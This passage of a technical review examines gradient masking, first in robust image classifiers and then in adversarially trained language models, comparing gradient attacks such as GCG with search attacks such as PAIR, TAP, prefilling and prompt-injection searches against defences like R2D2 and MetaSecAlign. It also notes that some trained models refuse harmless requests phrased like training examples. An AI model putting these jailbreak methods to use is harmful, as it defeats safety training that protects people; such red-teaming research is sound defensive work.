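The gap is even wider for JEM-10, a classifier trained to model images as well as label them, which adjusts each image in ten random steps before classifying it. Square Attack left 79.32% accuracy and Auto-PGD left 11.69%. Randomness explains only a small part of this gap. Croce and Hein computed the adversarial images on JEM-0, a version in which randomness has little influence, and reused them on JEM-10. The gap was almost as wide on JEM-0 itself, where Square Attack left 73.12% and Auto-PGD left 7.19%. The tests don't explain why Square Attack failed on JEM-0.

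### A front end that hides gradients

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, separated the effect of masked gradients from that of randomness. They placed a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier and trained only this front end, adversarially, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The front end barely changes the image. It is fully differentiable and has a connection that passes the image straight through, which normally helps gradients.

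They also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three networks at random for each query. The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images, at $\epsilon=8/255$. Zero-order PGD estimates gradients from the scores. The bypass attack ignores the front end and follows the gradient of the classifier behind it.

| Network | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | Zero-order PGD | Bypass |
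|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91 | 0 | 1 | 3 | not needed |
| With front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random choice of three ordinary | 92 | 2 | 76 | 66 | not needed |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

The front end defeated PGD and random choice defeated Square Attack, but neither defense stopped both attacks on its own. With both in place, both attacks failed, and the network kept 74% accuracy under Square Attack even though its robust accuracy was at most 3%. Combining averaged gradients with Square Attack still left accuracy at 70%.

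PGD worked on the ordinary ensemble without averaging, because the three networks shared a design and one perturbation often fooled them all. On ensembles of three networks with different designs, PGD without averaging left about 65% accuracy, and the averaged version in AutoAttack was much stronger.

The masking in the single network with a front end probably comes from a rough loss rather than a flat one, because zero-order PGD succeeds on that network. Estimated gradients can get past small ripples in the loss but not wide flat areas. Boytsov and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

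They repeated the experiment with adversarially trained classifiers behind the front end. The next table gives accuracy in per cent for single networks at $\epsilon=8/255$. The transfer attack computes its examples on the classifier without the front end.

| $\epsilon$ in training | No attack | All gradient attacks in AutoAttack | With Square Attack added | Transfer from the bare classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
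| 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| 4/255 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 56.4 | 32.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |

In the bottom row, the gradient attacks missed adversarial examples for at least 39.0% of the images (82.6 minus 43.6). Square Attack recovered 21.8 of these percentage points, or at most 56% of the missed examples. When Boytsov and colleagues used a randomised ensemble instead, Square Attack recovered 2.0 points out of at least 37.0, or about 5%.

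Zero-order PGD was 9 to 13 points weaker than true PGD on three ordinary adversarially trained networks without a front end, which were tested for comparison. This is what one would expect if their gradients were sound. Another of Athalye and colleagues' signs also correctly indicated that the gradients of the networks with front ends were misleading. The accuracy of these networks fell slowly as $\epsilon$ grew and stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel completely.

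A researcher who relies on standard tools could miss all this. When AutoAttack detects randomness, it prints a warning and suggests its version for randomised networks, which contains only gradient attacks and so omits Square Attack. Square Attack would have found little on the ensembles anyway.

### Measuring masking directly

Gomes proposes to measure the quality of the gradients instead of inferring it from a contest between attacks. The two most successful measures are cosine similarities, where 1 means that two changes point the same way. One compares the FGSM perturbation with the result of ten PGD steps. The other, which Gomes calls PGD collinearity, compares the perturbations at consecutive PGD iterations and averages the results. A third measure is the linearisation error,

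$$\frac{|\hat\ell(x')-\ell(x')|}{|\ell(x')|},$$

where $\ell(x')$ is the score of the originally predicted class at the altered image and $\hat\ell(x')$ is the score that the gradient at the original image predicts.

| Network | PGD accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-trained, 8/255 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
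| Feature scattering | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 |
| FGSM-trained, 16/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 |

Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation stand out from the nine other published defences in the study, whose FGSM–PGD similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.77. The measures also need only a few gradient steps per image.

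But the undefended network's similarity is as low as that of the masked ones, although PGD fools it on every image. Its loss is far from linear, but adversarial examples are so common that PGD succeeds anyway. Low similarity is therefore a warning only if the network also seems to resist PGD.

The validation is also partly circular, because Gomes judges the measures by how well they track the difference between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under stronger attacks. A measure that compares FGSM with PGD is almost bound to do well on that test. The values also depend on the network's design, so each design needs a robust network as a baseline. The paper is a single-author preprint with some drafting notes still in the text, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

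Flat losses are a more basic problem. Gomes treats a large gradient as a sign of masking, which fits the sharp curvature that single-step training produces. But where threshold filters block the gradient, as they may on MNIST, the gradient is small or exactly zero, so this measure would show unusually little sign of masking.

### Reading a win, a loss or a tie

If a black-box attack leaves lower accuracy than PGD by more than the sampling error, its result lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy. To find out why PGD did worse, the tester can change its loss, target class, starting points and step size, and average the gradients if the network is randomized. If the improved PGD matches the black-box attack, as it did on six of the seven networks above, the gradients were usable and the original attack was weak. If it doesn't, the black-box attack probably overestimates robust accuracy too.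 For example, Square Attack left 60.8% accuracy on the front-end network trained at 8/255, whose robust accuracy is at most 43.6%.

When a black-box attack finds fewer adversarial examples than a gradient attack, this is evidence of sound gradients only to the extent that the black-box attack would have found hidden examples. A tester could estimate this by attaching the front end to the network under test, checking that PGD now fails, and counting how many of the hidden examples the black-box attack recovers. In the 8/255 experiment, Square Attack recovered 56% at best. On Madry's CIFAR-10 network, it added at most 24 images to targeted Auto-PGD's total, so at a 56% recovery rate about 43 images in 10,000 would have been hidden. At the randomised ensemble's 5% recovery rate, the estimate would be more than 400. Both estimates assume that naturally hidden examples are as easy to find as those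 hidden by the front end, which may be optimistic.

On CIFAR-10, gradient-free and gradient-based attacks rarely perform equally well, so a near-tie is a warning that the model's gradients may be misleading. On each of Croce and Hein's 28 networks, Square Attack was either at least 2.85 points stronger than cross-entropy Auto-PGD or at least 4.15 points weaker. In Gomes's tests, SPSA was between 2.5 and 12.5 points weaker than PGD on the nine published defences that showed no other signs of masking. It came within half a point of PGD on feature scattering and adversarial interpolation, where PGD had overstated robust accuracy by at least 28.5 and 34.5 points respectively.

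## Evidence from adversarially trained language models

On images, PGD and a black-box attack can search the same threat set, so if the black-box attack does better, PGD must have missed adversarial examples. Black-box attacks also beat gradient attacks on several adversarially trained language models, often by wide margins. But on language models the two kinds of attack usually search different sets of inputs, so these results are much weaker evidence about the models' gradients.

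### Discrete inputs and larger threat sets

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers called its embedding. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker tries to get an answer anyway. The attack success rate here is the share of all test requests that the model complies with, including any it would have answered without an attack.

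A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but an attacker has to replace a token whole. The gradient predicts that replacing embedding $e$ with $e'$ changes the loss by about

$$\nabla_e L\cdot(e'-e),$$

which is accurate only if the two embeddings are close. Suppose that embeddings are single numbers, that the only tokens are at 0 and 1, and that the attacker wants to lower the loss $L(u)=u^2-0.5u$. At 0 the slope is −0.5, so the gradient predicts that switching to the other token will lower the loss by 0.5. The switch actually raises it by 0.5. The loss is lowest at 0.25, where there is no token. The gradient is correct in this example, and an attacker who could change the embedding directly would benefit from following it.

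The best-known gradient attack on language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to the request. It uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model to see which ones help. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) puts five GCG steps at 5 gradients and 2,565 model evaluations, so GCG relies heavily on queries even though it uses gradients. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token changes and about $10^{90}$ possible versions.

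Attackers with full access to a model can also perturb the embeddings themselves. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes such attacks as considerably more powerful than attacks on tokens, at least at that time. The perturbed embeddings generally match no real tokens, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, so they can't be typed into a chat window.

The threat set is also much less clearly defined for language models than for images. An attacker might be limited to adding a suffix, or be free to rewrite the whole request. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) contrast bounded changes that preserve an input's meaning with tests of language models, which allow any input. A model trained against one kind of change may therefore be tested against a very different kind.

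### A model trained on adversarial suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 harmful requests (400 of them text only), to test a model they had trained with their own method, R2D2. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B while using GCG to keep updating a pool of 180 attack prompts against it. The training raised the probability of a fixed refusal and lowered the probability of the reply that the attack prompts were designed to elicit.

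The table compares R2D2 with Zephyr 7B, which comes from the same base model but was not trained to avoid harmful answers. The figures are attack success rates, in per cent, on the text requests. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in response to the target's replies.

| Attack | Uses gradients | What it changes | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | yes | suffix | 69.5 | 5.5 |
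| AutoPrompt | yes | suffix | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| GCG, one suffix for many requests | yes | suffix | 62.5 | 4.9 |
| GCG, transferred | of four other models | suffix | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Zero-shot generation | no | whole prompt | 60.0 | 7.2 |
| Stochastic few-shot | no | whole prompt | 62.0 | 43.5 |
| PAIR | no | whole prompt | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | no | whole prompt | 66.5 | 60.8 |

(The main text of the paper gives 5.9% for GCG on R2D2.)

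GCG beat PAIR by 10.7 points on Zephyr but trailed it by 42.5 points on R2D2. The Boundary Attack similarly overtook PGD on the PGD-trained MNIST network, but both of those attacks searched for changes of the same Euclidean length. Here PAIR may change the whole prompt and GCG only the suffix. Mazeika and colleagues note that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training.

GCG even did worse against R2D2 than no attack. When Mazeika and colleagues submitted the requests unchanged, R2D2 complied with 14.2% of them, compared with 5.5% under GCG. Adding the suffix therefore turned an answer into a refusal for at least 8.7% of the requests. Most of this difference comes from requests that include background material or ask for copyrighted text, which make up half of the text requests. On these, the compliance rates work out at about 27% without an attack and 11% under GCG.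 On the other half, they were 1.0% and 0.0%.

Some FGSM-trained image networks were likewise more accurate under attack than on unaltered images. R2D2 may have learned to refuse requests that end in an odd-looking suffix. If so, its gradients could be sound, and GCG would fail because every input it can try ends in such a suffix.

The two versions of GCG that use one suffix for many requests come closest to sharing a threat set. The white-box version succeeded on 4.9% of requests and the transferred version on none. But the transferred suffixes were optimized on Llama 2 and Vicuna models, which had no R2D2 training, so their failure is little evidence that R2D2's gradients are sound.

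### Models trained on perturbed embeddings and activations

Running GCG inside the training loop takes a lot of compute. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced it with ten signed gradient steps on the embeddings, much like PGD on pixels. Each token's embedding could move a Euclidean distance of at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Generating an adversarial example this way took about 1/128 as much compute as in R2D2. They used two versions of the training, CAT and CAPO. Fine-tuning with CAPO but without the perturbations did not improve robustness.

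The trained models were attacked with GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, a gradient-free attack that evolves handwritten prompts. On a Zephyr model trained with CAT, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests, compared with 40% on R2D2. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, none of the three attacks succeeded after CAPO, but PAIR still often succeeded after CAT. The test used only 40 requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7% even where no attack succeeded.

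Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks, which need less compute, could replace GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only four models, all versions of Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model. Since both attacks use gradients, misleading gradients could weaken both and produce the same correlation.

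Some of the apparent robustness depended on how a request was worded. Both R2D2 and the models of Xhonneux and colleagues tended to refuse requests with the grammatical form of the training examples, even harmless ones, and to comply with harmful requests phrased differently. Gradient attacks on a suffix would not reveal this, because they do not change the wording of the request itself.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used PGD to perturb a model's internal activations at several layers, with a Euclidean limit at each. They combined this with embedding perturbations and ordinary refusal training, which uses pairs of harmful and harmless replies. The next table gives success rates in per cent for Llama 3 8B, with the last two columns averaged over three training runs. Prefilling supplies the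 beginning of the model's own reply, so it lies outside any set of prompts.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Original model | Refusal training only | With both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | yes | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| AutoPrompt | yes | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | no | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | no | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |

GCG was more than twice as successful as PAIR on the original model, but less successful than PAIR after refusal training. Refusal training involves no gradient attack, so a gradient-free attack can overtake GCG even when the model hasn't been trained against gradient attacks. Adding the perturbations lowered all four rates and left PAIR only 2.4 points ahead. This lead may not be real, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic grader counted were false.

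*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses simplified linear models to study why training on embeddings protects against attacks in real text, and tests an improved version of the training on six language models with six attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 result that training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones. If so, an attacker may gain less from lengthening the suffix than from making a different kind of change, such as rewording the request.

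### Gradient, search and human attacks on recent defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, broke 12 defences with attacks adapted to each. They used gradients against only one, RPO, which adds a protective prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Against RPO, the gradient-based attack GCG succeeded on 96% of HarmBench requests, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 98%. The two attacks produce different kinds of text, so the 2-point gap would be weak evidence of how much gradients help, even if RPO trained the model itself.

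Three of the other defences did train the model on adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues attacked these without gradients:

| Defence | Task for the attacker | Gradient-free attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | get harmful answers | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | make the model output a set phrase | reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | make an agent take harmful actions | evolutionary search | 96% |

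In the last two rows, the attacker controls only text that the model reads as data. A fixed set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, so the search showed that this result greatly overstated the model's robustness. The training still slowed the attacker somewhat, since the search needed a median of 37 queries to succeed, compared with 14 on Llama 3.3 70B, the model MetaSecAlign was made from.

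Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to early image defences trained on fixed or weak attacks, and contrast them with PGD training, which optimises new attacks throughout training. The high attack success rates therefore don't show that PGD-style training fails on language models.

They also compared their search with people who took part in a prize competition. At least one participant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, which covered various models and defences. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios with up to 800 queries, and the best individual among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Both the participants and the search could write any text in the same place, so the comparison is within one threat set. Neither used gradients. The search had only one run per scenario, so restarts might have closed much of the gap.

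This result would be very surprising on images, because PGD finds adversarial images far better than people can. Nasr and colleagues recommend attacks that work directly on text because gradient attacks on language models are still unreliable. An attack that is unreliable on ordinary models can easily do worse than other attacks on an adversarially trained one, regardless of how the training changed the gradients.

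### Separating the explanations

Most of the large gaps arise because the attacks have different threat sets. On R2D2, every suffix attack in the table succeeded on less than 6% of requests, while three of the four attacks that could rewrite the prompt succeeded on more than 40%. R2D2 may have few adversarial suffixes but many adversarial rewordings. Robustness to one set of changes need not extend to another, as was also the case for the MNIST network under Euclidean attacks.

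GCG might also have had the wrong objective. It tries to make a particular reply likely, and R2D2's training directly lowers the probability of that reply, so the model could still give harmful answers that begin differently. The stochastic few-shot attack suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. It writes complete prompts and uses the probability of a similar target reply to choose among its earlier attempts. Its success rate was 43.5%, compared with 7.2% for zero-shot generation, which lacks this feedback. The probability of the target reply therefore still seems to be a useful guide when the attacker can change the whole prompt.

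A weak discrete optimiser is harder to rule out. Mazeika and colleagues found that GCG could not reach a low loss on R2D2, but this could mean either that no suffix works or that GCG can't find the ones that do. On ordinary models such as Qwen2.5-3B, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces GCG's exact gradient with a prediction from the model's internal state and keeps the rest of the suffix search the same. The success rates were similar, with overlapping confidence intervals, so a rough gradient seems to be enough for GCG to shortlist candidate tokens.

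The paper also reports a baseline with random suffixes, which did not account for the attack's success. This baseline used one suffix per request, with no search, so it doesn't show how well GCG would do if it chose its shortlist at random and still ran the model on every candidate.

Running that random version on R2D2, with the same suffix length and number of evaluations as GCG, would be a good test of whether the gradients are misleading. If it found suffixes that GCG missed, the gradient would be a worse guide than chance. If the two did equally well, an attack on the suffix's embeddings would help explain why. If that attack succeeded easily, the gradients would be usable and the difficulty would be finding real tokens with the same effect.

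None of the comparisons above tests both a gradient attack and a gradient-free one within the same threat set on an adversarially trained language model. The transferred suffixes come closest, but they rely on other models' gradients. These results therefore do not show whether adversarial training masks gradients in language models.
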